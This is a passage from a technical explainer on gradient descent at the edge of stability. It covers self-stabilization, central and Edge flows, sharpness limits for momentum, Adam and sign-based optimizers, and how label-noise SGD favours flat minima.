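They divide the resulting behavior into four stages. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step, which is progressive sharpening. When the sharpness passes 2/η, y becomes positive and the oscillation grows by a factor of 1 + ηy at each step. Once βx²/2 exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall, although the oscillation is still growing. Finally, the sharpness drops below 2/η, the factor becomes smaller than 1, and the oscillation shrinks until the sharpness can rise again.

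The two pushes balance when y = 0 and βx²/2 = α, which happens at an amplitude of

δ = √(2α/β)

At this equilibrium the weights still jump between x = δ and x = −δ, but the sharpness stays at 2/η. Stronger sharpening requires a larger oscillation to cancel it. If the sharpness responds more steeply to the weights (a larger β), a smaller oscillation is enough.

Away from the equilibrium the system cycles. Let X stand for the size of x and Y for the excess sharpness, and replace the steps by smooth motion in training time t, which advances by η at each step:

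dX/dt = XY

dY/dt = α − βX²/2

Damian and colleagues point out that a change of variables turns these equations into the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Excess sharpness corresponds to the prey and the oscillation to the predators: the oscillation grows when there is excess sharpness, and a large oscillation uses it up. As in that model, one quantity never changes:

(X/δ)² − ln (X/δ)² − 1 + Y²/α

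The conserved quantity is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and the smooth system repeatedly traces a closed curve along which it is constant. The value of this quantity determines how large the cycles are. If X is very small when the sharpness crosses 2/η, the logarithm makes the quantity large, and both the sharpness and the oscillation swing widely. This happens because a smaller oscillation takes longer to grow to δ, and the sharpness keeps rising in the meantime.

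### One cycle in numbers

Take η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000. The threshold is 200, the sharpness rises by ηα = 0.5 per step when there is no oscillation, and δ = √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The two equations become

x′ = −(1 + 0.01y)x

y′ = y + 0.5 − 50x²

Start exactly at the threshold, y = 0, with a small displacement of x = 0.02. An oscillation of size x also lifts the loss above the valley floor by half the curvature times x², which is x²/η near the threshold. Iterating the equations gives:

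| Step | Sharpness, 200 + y | Size of x | Extra loss, x²/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 204.8 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 209.2 | 0.048 | 0.23 |
| 28 | 211.3 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 34 | 208.3 | 0.193 | 3.71 |
| 39 | 198.6 | 0.245 | 6.00 |
| 44 | 188.1 | 0.178 | 3.17 |
| 49 | 185.7 | 0.087 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 189.8 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 194.7 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 199.7 | 0.006 | 0.00 |

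For the first 20 steps, little visibly changes except the sharpness, which rises slowly. It peaks at step 28, just as the oscillation passes 0.1. The oscillation keeps growing for another 11 steps, because the sharpness is still above the threshold of 200 for nearly all of them, and the loss spikes. By step 39 the sharpness is below the threshold and the oscillation begins to shrink, but it stays above 0.1 until step 48 and keeps pushing the sharpness down, to a low of 185.7. After that the oscillation is negligible, and the sharpness climbs at close to 0.5 per step, reaching 200 again at step 81.

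The loss in a real run also has long quiet stretches and short spikes. Cohen and colleagues also saw a delay between the crossing and the spike, although theirs was longer.

When the sharpness returns to 200, x is 0.006 instead of 0.02, so the next cycle will be larger. The difference comes from taking finite steps, since the smooth equations would have brought x back to 0.02. If the two equations were a complete description, the swings would grow over time, but in networks with one unstable direction they shrink. Damian and colleagues measured this in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, and in each the oscillation settled at δ after a few cycles.

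Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found one thing that can make up the difference. His example is a valley whose two walls need not be equally steep:

½(c + ζx)x²

together with a slight slope that moves the weights along the floor towards larger c. The number ζ measures the asymmetry of the walls. Berthier calculated the slow change in an energy that is equivalent to the conserved quantity above, and found it proportional to 2 − 9ζ². With symmetric walls, where the example reduces almost exactly to the two equations, the energy grows. If ζ² is above 2/9 it decays, and the run spirals in to the equilibrium. Why the losses of neural networks should consistently fall on the decaying side is an open problem.

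### Testing the assumptions

If movement along the top eigenvector holds the sharpness down, removing that movement should let the sharpness rise. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in 2018, before the theory existed. They trained a convolutional network for four passes through the data, then continued training in several ways. When they removed the part of each step along the top eigenvector, the network moved into a sharper region, at about the same loss as ordinary SGD. When they kept only that part, the network moved to a flatter region but the loss went up. These runs used mini-batches, so the mechanism was not the only influence on sharpness, but both results are in the direction it predicts.

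The derivation assumes that α is positive but doesn't explain why it would be. If α becomes negative, there is no equilibrium amplitude, because both terms lower the sharpness. The sharpness drops below the threshold, the oscillation dies out, and training leaves the edge. This can happen late in training with cross-entropy, where the sharpness tends to fall anyway.

It also needs a single unstable direction, with the second-largest eigenvalue staying clearly below 2/η. This assumption fails in many ordinary runs. Cohen and colleagues observed that the other large eigenvalues keep rising after the first reaches the threshold, and reach it one after another. Damian and colleagues found that the behavior was fairly regular with one unstable eigenvalue and looked much more chaotic with several. Where the two largest eigenvalues coincide, the identity ∇S = ∇³L(u, u) is no longer well defined.

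Berthier extended the equations to this case. With k unstable directions, the single number y becomes a symmetric k × k matrix, which records the excess curvature along each direction and the coupling between each pair. For two directions, the matrix has three distinct entries to hold steady but the oscillation has only two amplitudes, so an exact balance is possible only by coincidence. The oscillation can still produce the right push on average, but only by changing continually, so the fluctuations persist. Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on part of CIFAR-10. As the equations predict, the swings in sharpness faded while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then grew when a second reached it and did not fade again.

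Self-stabilization can also start too late. Below the threshold the oscillation shrinks at every step, and if nothing disturbs the weights, x may be tiny when the sharpness reaches 2/η. In the example with unequal walls, Berthier included a slight constant push across the valley, which keeps x from vanishing. Without the push, the sharpness rose far past the threshold before the oscillation was large enough to reduce it, and the correction was then so large that the run diverged. He conjectures that some disturbance is always necessary, but that a very small one is enough, such as a sideways slope in the loss or numerical rounding. Gradient noise is another possible source.

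If training starts with the sharpness well above the threshold, the weights may also diverge before the sharpness has time to fall. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why it helps to use warmup, the common practice of raising the step size gradually at the beginning of training. Each small increase leaves the sharpness only slightly above the new threshold, and self-stabilization can then bring it down a little at a time.

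The cubic approximation requires the third derivatives of the loss to change slowly. Some of the experiments by Damian and colleagues violated this condition, especially those with the logistic loss, and for these they had to use more general equations, though the cycles looked much the same.

### What the proofs cover

The usual proof that GD lowers the loss relies on the descent lemma, which guarantees a decrease at every step as long as the curvature stays below 2/η. This guarantee no longer holds at the edge, and *Edge Flow* (2026) notes that this makes the global behavior of GD hard to analyze there, even for convex losses. Rigorous results have mostly come from models with a few weights.

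The two-weight network with squared error turns out to be a poor model of the edge. GD converges on it from above the threshold, but the sharpness ends well below 2/η, as in the catapult example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, got the realistic behavior by adding depth. They used a chain of four weights with loss ½(1 − xyzw)², started with z = x and w = y so that only two numbers vary. Let b = xy − 1, which is zero at a minimum, and let a measure the position along the curve of minima, with a = 0 where the sharpness is exactly 2/η and a > 0 where it is higher. After two steps, approximately,

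b″ = b + 8√η ab − 16b³

a″ = a − 4η√η b²

If a is positive, the middle term makes the oscillation b grow, and the cubic term stops it once b² is about ½√η a. From then on, b depends on a. The oscillation pushes a down and shrinks as a falls, so by the time the sharpness reaches 2/η, the oscillation is too small to push it much further. The two-weight network has no cubic term, so the oscillation is still large when the sharpness crosses 2/η and pushes the sharpness far past that value.

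Zhu and colleagues proved that, from a sizeable region of starting points, GD on their example converges to a minimum whose sharpness lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. The proof requires a step size below 1/8,000,000, although their simulations show the same behavior at η = 0.2. It also covers only starting points near the minima, because farther away the outcome depends on the starting point in a fractal pattern.

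Gan found a condition that covers this example and many others. Consider losses of the form l(xy), and write l₂, l₃ and l₄ for the second, third and fourth derivatives of l at its minimum. The minimum is product-stable if

P = 3l₃² − l₂l₄

is positive. In that case, GD applied directly to l with a step size slightly too large does not diverge. It settles into a jump between two fixed points, one on each side of the minimum. When the argument of l is a product xy, the jumping gradually shrinks x² + y² and with it the sharpness, until the minimum becomes stable and the run converges. For small η and a start far enough above the threshold, but not too far, the final sharpness is about

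2/η − (3l₂⁴/P)η

For the four-weight chain, l₂ = 2, l₃ = 6 and l₄ = 6, so P = 96 and the sharpness ends about η/2 below the threshold, well inside the range that Zhu and colleagues proved. For plain squared error, P is zero and the theorem does not apply, which fits the different behavior of the two-weight network. Two-class cross-entropy, which earlier proofs had not covered in general form, has positive P everywhere. When the labels are not completely certain, it also has a minimum at a finite point, as the theorem requires.

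*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) later extended the argument from these losses of two numbers to networks with a whole surface of minima. It separates the motion into a part across the surface, which can settle into a stable jump between two points, and a part along it, which drifts towards lower sharpness. Whether the jump is stable depends on a quantity that generalizes P. If this quantity is positive at some minimum, the largest eigenvalue is unique, and the sharpness changes along the surface, then GD with η exactly equal to 2/S at that minimum converges to the surface from every starting point close enough to it.

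The theorem does not specify how close is close enough, and its main condition has to be checked by measurement. Gan computed the relevant quantity in a tanh network on 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, at thresholds of 40 and 100, and found it clearly positive while the sharpness hovered at the edge. No theory yet explains why it would be positive in trained networks.

The theorem of Damian and colleagues applies to more realistic losses, but only for a limited time. Under the assumptions above, which they checked numerically, the equations predict the loss and the sharpness up to small errors for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). Small cycles last about 4.4/(η√α) steps, or 63 steps in the numerical example, so the guarantee covers some fixed number of cycles, not a whole training run. In their experiments the agreement lasted much longer, and the weights stayed close to the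 path GD would take if it could never enter regions with sharpness above 2/η. Nobody has proved that a real network stays near that path until training ends. Berthier's treatment of several unstable directions is a formal calculation without error bounds, and he presents its results as well-supported conjectures.

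## The time-averaged path of training at the edge of stability

At the edge of stability, the weights jump across a valley at every step, and the loss and the sharpness swing over tens of steps. These swings are hard to predict in detail, especially with several unstable directions. Their average effect on the weights is much easier to predict, because the oscillation across the valley must, on average, be just strong enough to cancel the upward pressure on the sharpness.

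In the numerical cycle described earlier, the size of the oscillation x varied between 0.006 and 0.245 and the sharpness between 185.7 and 211.3, but after 81 steps the sharpness was back at about 200. Each step added 0.5 to the sharpness and subtracted 50x², so for these changes to cancel, the average of x² must have been about 0.5/50 = 0.01. A larger or smaller cycle would have had the same average, because the argument depends only on the sharpness returning to where it started. The average of x is close to zero, since x changes sign at every step.

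### Gradient descent with a limit on sharpness

Damian and colleagues used the self-stabilization equations to prove that GD stays near a path that does not oscillate. The path lies in the set of weights where S is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along the top eigenvector u. The second condition places the path on the valley floor. Each step along the path is an ordinary GD step followed by a move to the nearest point in the set. This procedure is projected gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function under a constraint. Here it minimizes the training loss subject to S ≤ 2/η.

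Let θₜ be the weights under ordinary GD and θₜ† the weights on the projected path. The theorem states that

θₜ = θₜ† + predicted oscillation + error of order εδ

L(θₜ) = L(θₜ†) + xₜ²/η + error of order εδ²/η

where δ is the equilibrium amplitude, as before, and ε is the largest value of η√α along the path. The oscillation has a size of order δ, so the error in the weights is smaller than the oscillation by a factor of about ε. In the numerical example, ε is 0.07.

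The proof assumes a single unstable direction and covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, but in experiments the match lasted much longer. In the same runs, the distance between GD and gradient flow grew steadily.

The theorem also explains why the loss falls in the long run despite its spikes. The projected path never leaves the stable region, so the descent lemma applies and the loss along that path falls at every step. The spikes come from the term xₜ²/η, which dominates over short stretches but stays bounded, so the steady decline eventually outweighs it.

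### Deriving the central flow

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) replaced the projected steps with a differential equation for the average path, which they called the central flow. Their derivation is informal, but it covers any number of unstable directions.

Start with one. Write the weights as θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is their average over many steps and x is the displacement along u. The gradient at the actual weights is then approximately

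∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term makes the weights jump back and forth, and it averages to zero because x does. The last term, the source of self-stabilization, survives the averaging. Writing σ² for the average of x² gives

dθ̄/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where t is training time, which advances by η at each step. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Under this equation, it changes at the rate

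dS/dt = α − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

Setting the rate to zero gives σ² = 2α/‖∇S‖². This is the square of the equilibrium amplitude δ. In the numerical example it equals 0.01, the average found above. If α is negative, σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge to follow gradient flow.

Substituting σ² back into the equation for θ̄ cancels the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. Suppose the downhill direction −∇L is (3, 4), and the sharpness depends only on the first coordinate and increases with it. Gradient flow moves the weights at velocity (3, 4), and the loss falls at a rate of 3² + 4² = 25. The central flow moves them at (0, 4), and the loss falls at a rate of 16. Removing a component this way can slow the descent but can never make the loss rise along the central flow.

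### Several unstable directions

When several eigenvalues have reached 2/η, the displacement is a vector d in the space of all the unstable directions. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ, the covariance matrix of the oscillation. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the weights oscillate along each axis, and the others measure how the oscillations are correlated. The same averaging argument gives

dθ̄/dt = −∇L − ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩

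Here ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of H and Σ, and the gradient is taken with Σ held fixed. The extra drift moves the weights towards lower curvature along the directions in which they oscillate most.

Cohen and colleagues determine Σ by imposing three conditions, which only one matrix satisfies. No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may involve only directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and Σ must be a possible covariance matrix, which rules out negative variances.

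To keep two eigenvalues at 2/η, the flow must satisfy three linear equations, one for each curvature and one for the coupling between them. The covariance matrix Σ has three unknowns (two variances and a covariance), whereas a pair of fixed amplitudes would give only two. The actual motion may therefore stay irregular while its covariance is predictable.

Solving these equations is not always enough, because the solution would keep every eigenvalue at the threshold there forever, and it may contain a negative variance. Under the three conditions, oscillation can lower an eigenvalue but not raise it, and it acts only on eigenvalues at the threshold. In the same way, a floor can push a ball up but not pull it down, and only while the two touch. If the loss gradient would lower an eigenvalue anyway, the oscillation in that direction can stop and the eigenvalue can fall below the threshold.

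The covariance also determines how far the average training loss is above the loss at θ̄. Each unstable direction has a curvature of 2/η, so the gap is the sum of the variances divided by η. In the numerical example the gap is 0.01/0.01 = 1, although the spike reaches 6. Averaging the weights over recent steps, or lowering the step size at the end of training, would give a loss close to the one at θ̄.

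In the central flow, the step size η limits the sharpness to 2/η and sets how far the weights move per step. The second effect disappears when time is measured as η times the number of steps. A larger step size therefore moves the weights faster through a smaller region, but only the smaller region changes their path.

### How closely the flow matches training

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) and a vision transformer on part of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. They trained three sequence models to sort short lists: an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba, a more recent alternative to the transformer. They trained each network with squared error and, separately, with cross-entropy, and always started GD and the flow from the same weights.

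In the vision transformer, with η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Gradient flow then moved steadily away from GD, while the central flow remained close. Just after the first crossing, however, the central flow matched GD less well than gradient flow did, because it begins to limit the sharpness immediately, whereas real oscillations take time to grow. Later in the run, when three eigenvalues were at the edge, the central flow correctly predicted the average size of the oscillation along each direction, even though the oscillations looked erratic.

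Across the six architectures, the flow generally stayed much closer to GD than gradient flow did, and it reproduced the smoothed loss curve and the network's predictions.

The central flow matched gradient descent (GD) less closely as the step size grew. With very large steps, GD sometimes diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. Large spikes could also push the weights away from the predicted path. In some runs, the terms left out of the Taylor expansion made the predicted covariance slightly wrong, and the errors accumulated. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

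ReLU units and max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several signals, often made the approximation fail because they put kinks in the loss. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a smooth activation function into ReLU, the flow became less accurate for both the weights and the network's outputs. The evidence is therefore strongest for small, smooth networks trained with squared error at moderate step sizes. Larger tests take a lot of computation because the flow requires the top eigenvectors and third derivatives of the loss all along the path.

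Berthier has since derived the central flow for GD more systematically, using the method of multiple scales, a standard way to separate fast motion from slow. The original work did not cover momentum, but *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) constructs central flows for momentum and for the Adam optimizer.

### Models that keep the oscillation

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η and computes the oscillation needed to keep it there. *Edge Flow* presents a model in which the limit instead arises from the feedback itself. The model tracks the center of the oscillation θ̄, its direction u and its size x, using three equations:

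dθ̄/dt = −½[∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu)]

du/dt = 2(Hu − (uᵀHu)u)

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The first equation moves the center along the average of the downhill directions at the two ends of the oscillation. Expanding it for small x gives the same push towards lower sharpness as before. The second equation turns u towards the top eigenvector. The third is the growth rule from the self-stabilization equations.

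Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles through shrinking swings. GD behaves the same way when it first reaches the edge, but the central flow leaves this out. If x starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the model reduces to gradient flow, so simulations of the model keep x above a small minimum. Raising that minimum from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ in a small network reduced the overshoot and the first loss spike, but the oscillation later settled at the same size.

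The paper tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with both losses, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Edge Flow tracked the loss, the sharpness and the weights in all six cases. For the convolutional network with squared error, the paper also ran the central flow. The two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to GD, which suggests the initial overshoot made little difference to the long-term path in that run.

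A large step limits the sharpness and also moves the center farther at once, and the model can separate these two effects. To isolate the first, the paper kept 2/η fixed but divided each movement of the center into smaller ones. The loss spikes disappeared, and the sharpness still settled at 2/η. In a small network with η = 0.4, GD diverged within a few steps, while a simulation with four movements per step trained stably, though it too diverged at about η = 0.5. So the limit on sharpness does not require the spikes, at least in this network.

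No one has yet proved that Edge Flow is accurate, and its use of a single direction u is a simplification when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. However, it takes less compute than the central flow, and at its coarsest setting it takes about three times as much as GD.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), an earlier alternative, treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's center and extent. The paper's comparisons began only after GD had settled at the edge. In them, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. When *Edge Flow* tested Rod Flow from the beginning of training, the sharpness rose past 2/η and kept rising. In Rod Flow's equations, the ordinary loss gradient dominates the small initial oscillation, so crossing the threshold does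 not trigger the exponential growth in the oscillation that would bring the sharpness back down.

### What the prediction requires

All these flows are differential equations, so they need a starting point. The initial weights, the training data and the step size together determine the central flow's path. The step size alone determines only the stability limit, which is the same for every seed. Different initial weights can lead to different solutions within that limit.

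For example, in the two-weight network with target 1, the sharpness threshold is 5 when η = 0.4. Starting from u = 1, v = 0, the central flow ends at about (1.27, 0.79), with a sharpness of 2.24. Starting from u = 1.73, v = 0, it ends at about (1.82, 0.55), with a sharpness of 3.61. Neither path reaches the threshold, so both follow gradient flow and keep their initial imbalance u² − v².

Actual gradient descent would shrink the imbalance a little along the way, an effect the central flow omits. Cohen and colleagues tested a known correction for finite steps, a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. This correction improved the prediction only slightly while training was stable and failed at the edge of stability.

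Although the path is predictable, finding its end point requires simulating all of it, because the equations use the gradient and curvature at each point the path reaches. This simulation takes more computation than training the network. The flows are mainly useful for separating the effects of the step size from those of the starting point.

### What other optimizers limit

The limit 2/η on the largest Hessian eigenvalue is specific to plain GD. Momentum changes the number. On a quadratic with curvature a, standard momentum gives

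xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where β is now the momentum parameter. At the boundary of stability, x jumps between two opposite values forever, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ₋₁ = −xₜ. Substituting this gives −1 = 1 − ηa + 2β, or a = (2 + 2β)/η. The last term carries over part of the previous jump, which went the opposite way, and so dampens the next one. With β = 0.9 the limit is 3.8/η. Nesterov's variant computes the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the weights, which is farther out. The same substitution gives a lower limit, (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 1.36/η.

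These figures compare methods with the same η, but standard momentum with β = 0.9 also moves about ten times as fast as plain GD along gentle slopes. To match plain GD's speed, it needs a step size ten times smaller, which raises its sharpness limit to 38/η, where η is the step size of plain GD. At equal speed, full-batch training with momentum is therefore stable up to 19 times the sharpness limit of plain GD.

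RMSProp keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by √ν. The relevant curvature is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after a matching rescaling of the weights. Suppose two weights that don't interact in the loss have curvatures of 100 and 1, and values of √ν of 10 and 0.1. After rescaling, both directions have a curvature of 10.

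Oscillation can lower this preconditioned sharpness by moving the weights to a region of lower curvature, as in GD, or by enlarging the gradients, which raises ν and shortens the steps. The ordinary sharpness therefore has no fixed ceiling. Cohen and colleagues showed this with a simplified RMSProp that uses one step size for all the weights. At the edge, its actual step size adjusts to about 2/S, whatever the value of η.

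In that method, η instead controls how strongly oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The simplest case divides each step by the current length of the gradient, so every step has length η. If most of the movement is a jump between x and −x, then 2x = η and σ² is η²/4, so a larger η gives a stronger push. When Cohen and colleagues removed this push from the flow but kept the step size at 2/S, the path entered sharper regions, where the steps had to be smaller and the loss eventually fell more slowly.

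Adam combines RMSProp's scaling with momentum. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* cites experiments from 2022 in which Adam also reached an edge defined by the preconditioned sharpness. Because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, the calculation for momentum gives a limit of (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) if the scaling changes slowly. With the common setting β = 0.9, this is 38/η.

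The non-Euclidean methods in the same paper measure the length of a step differently. For each method, the paper defines sharpness as the largest value of pᵀHp over all steps p of length 1, where H is the Hessian. With Euclidean length, this is the largest eigenvalue of H. A sign-based method measures a step by its largest change to any single weight. Block coordinate descent updates only the layer with the largest gradient, and its sharpness is the largest curvature within any one layer, provided that H has no negative eigenvalues. Spectral descent, which underlies the optimizer Muon, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and measures a step by the most it can stretch a vector of length 1.

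| Method | Curvature it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GD | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2/η |
| Standard momentum, β = 0.9 | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum, β = 0.9 | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | about 1.36/η |
| RMSProp | Largest eigenvalue after rescaling by √ν | 2/η |
| Adam, β = 0.9 | Largest eigenvalue after rescaling by √ν | 38/η |
| Sign-based descent | Largest pᵀHp when no weight changes by more than 1 | 2/η |
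| Block coordinate descent | Largest eigenvalue within one layer | 2/η |
| Spectral descent | Largest pᵀHp when no layer's change stretches a vector by more than 1 | 2/η |

In experiments with fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, each method's own sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, sometimes slightly above. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η under both sign-based and spectral descent. For these two methods, the paper had to estimate the method's own sharpness by repeated searches, which can miss the true maximum. The theory is also weaker than for plain GD. On a quadratic, the paper proved convergence when this sharpness is below 2/η, but above 2/η it proved only that some starting points lead to divergence.

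The choice of method can reverse a judgment about which minima are stable. Consider two minima with these Hessians:

A = [4, 0; 0, 0]  and  B = [2, 2; 2, 2]

The valleys at A and B have the same shape, but the one at A lies along a weight axis and the one at B runs diagonally between the axes. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H is 4 at both. With a step size of η = 1/3, the stability threshold is 6, so plain gradient descent can settle at either. For a sign-based step p that changes both weights by 1, pᵀHp is 4 at A but 8 at B, so that method can settle only at A. Whether a solution counts as flat therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

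## What a limit on sharpness can and cannot select

Plain full-batch GD cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η, but this limit does not select among the minima below it. GD can settle at a minimum whose sharpness is 90% of the threshold or 10% of it, and it stays there because the gradient is zero. The projected descent that approximates GD at the edge also stops when it can no longer reduce the loss.

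A method that minimized sharpness, rather than only limiting it, would keep moving along the set of perfect fits until no small move led anywhere flatter. It might leave only one minimum available, whereas a limit leaves many. The phrase "large steps prefer flat minima" can describe either behavior.

A limit could single out the flattest minimum only if it equaled that minimum's sharpness. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, considers the loss (xy − 1)², whose minima have sharpness 4 and above. Only η = ½ would exclude all but the flattest. In simulations with that step size, GD moves around the flat minima in intricate patterns without converging.

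### Two features that always agree

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published paper. Suppose that two features of the input are perfectly correlated in the training data, like a shape and a color that always occur together. Feature 1 has strength c₁ = 2 and passes through the weights u₁ and v₁. Feature 2 has strength c₂ = 1 and passes through u₂ and v₂. The network adds the two results and has to output 1, so the loss is

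L = ½(c₁u₁v₁ + c₂u₂v₂ − 1)²

Let p be the share of the output that feature 1 supplies, between 0 and 1. Every value of p allows a perfect fit, but networks with different p would give different outputs for a new input that had only one of the features.

At a perfect fit, the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the squared length of the output's gradient:

S = c₁²(u₁² + v₁²) + c₂²(u₂² + v₂²)

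If each pair is balanced, then u₁² = v₁² = p/c₁ and u₂² = v₂² = (1 − p)/c₂, which gives

S = 2(c₁p + c₂(1 − p)) = 2(1 + p)

Unbalanced pairs with the same products have larger sums of squares, so this is the lowest sharpness possible for a given p. The minimum gets sharper as the network relies more on the stronger feature.

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Shares with a stable balanced minimum |
|---|---|---|
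| 0.4 | 5 | all |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | p below 0.67 |
| 0.667 | 3 | p below 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | p below 0.25 |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

Training with small steps from small initial weights favors feature 1, because its weights grow faster. Under gradient flow, the weights of feature 1 grow by a factor of k² in the time those of feature 2 grow by a factor of k. If all four weights start at 0.1, training ends at p = 0.93, with a sharpness of 3.86.

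With η = 2/3, that minimum is unstable. From the same start, GD's error oscillates, and the oscillation gradually shifts the output from feature 1 to feature 2. The run settles at about p = 0.47, just inside the limit. If the weights of feature 2 start at 0.5 instead, GD ends at about p = 0.16, close to the 0.20 that gradient flow would reach. Both end points are stable, but neither is the flattest minimum, which has p = 0.

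These are only two runs. The formula for S shows which minima can attract GD, but it doesn't show that training will reach one of them from a given start.

If the strengths are equal (c₁ = c₂ = c), the sharpness is 2c for every p, so the limit allows either all the balanced minima or none. In this case, each step multiplies all the weights of a balanced network by the same factor, so the starting weights alone determine p. Minimizing sharpness would not select among these minima either.

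The threshold can also rule out every perfect fit at once. Nar and Sastry studied a two-layer ReLU network trained with half the summed squared error. They proved that GD can almost surely converge only if, for each training input, the length of the input times the length of the network's output is at most 1/η. Every perfect fit has outputs equal to the labels, so this bound can show that a step size is too large for a dataset, but it cannot distinguish one perfect fit from another.

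### Where a rejected run goes

When a minimum is too sharp, the surrounding loss determines where the run goes next. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) consider a sharp local minimum in a small region, surrounded by a wider and gentler region that slopes towards a different minimum. They prove that if the step size is large enough to make GD unstable at the sharp minimum, but small enough to make progress in the gentler region, a run that enters the small region almost surely leaves it and ends up closer to the other minimum. With a small step size, some starting points lead to the sharp minimum instead.

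In this theorem, the slope outside the sharp region determines which way GD goes. If that slope led to another sharp minimum, the same instability would not guarantee a good outcome. Mohtashami and colleagues also looked for such an escape in a neural network. They found a point from which GD with a small step size converged to a nearby minimum. When they restarted from the same point with a large step size, GD escaped to a different minimum.

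### Label noise keeps the push going

In the valley with loss ½cx², oscillation lowers the curvature c by ½ηx² per step, but only until c is below 2/η and x shrinks to zero. A method has to keep x from shrinking to zero if it is to continue lowering c.

Label-noise SGD does this by adding σ or −σ, chosen at random, to each label every time it uses an example. Even at a perfect fit, the network then has errors to respond to. For the squared error, the resulting gradient noise has a variance proportional to the curvature. With one example per batch, a step in the valley becomes

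x′ = (1 − ηc)x + noise of variance η²σ²c

The variance of x stops changing when the noise adds as much as the factor (1 − ηc)² removes. Solving for that point gives

average of x² = ησ²/(2 − ηc)

so c falls on average by η²σ²/(4 − 2ηc) per step. This is positive at every stable curvature. Individual kicks are random and average to zero, but the drift they cause depends on x² and always has the same direction. For small η it is about η²σ²/4 per step, so a substantial change takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

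With many directions, the average of x² is nearly the same in each when η is small, so the pushes combine to lower the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) first characterized this effect for general networks in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They showed that a perfect fit attracts label-noise SGD exactly when, among perfect fits, it locally minimizes the average squared length of the model's gradient. For the squared error, this average is proportional to the trace.

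Their analysis covered only the region near one minimum. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) followed the motion over the full 1/η² steps. In the limit of small η, label-noise SGD follows a deterministic path along the set of minima, in the direction that lowers the trace fastest.

Larger step sizes change what the method minimizes. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, found that each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes

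−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2)

to the penalty. For small ηh this is about h/4, which recovers the trace, but it grows without bound as h approaches 2/η. Compared with a very flat direction, the push against an eigenvalue is twice as strong at half the threshold and ten times as strong at 90% of it. The proof requires a fixed margin below the threshold, so it does not cover training at the edge.

In the two-feature example, the trace equals the sharpness because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. Label-noise SGD therefore moves toward p = 0 from any balanced fit that uses feature 2 at all. GD with η = 2/3 stops at p = 0.47 or 0.16, depending on where it starts.

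Minimizing sharpness can reduce the influence of the starting weights in larger models too. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in the plane, using five random starts without label noise and ten with it. The networks trained without noise all fit the points, but their curves varied a great deal between the points. The networks trained with noise produced simple curves with few unnecessary bends. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves a stronger result for one family of networks: label-noise SGD comes arbitrarily close to the lowest trace of any perfect fit, whatever the initial weights.

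The difference can affect how much data a model needs. Li and colleagues studied a linear prediction rule with d coefficients, only κ of them nonzero, and wrote each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. Label-noise SGD recovers the rule from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas GD from very large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. For d = 10,000 and κ = 10, κ ln d is about 92.

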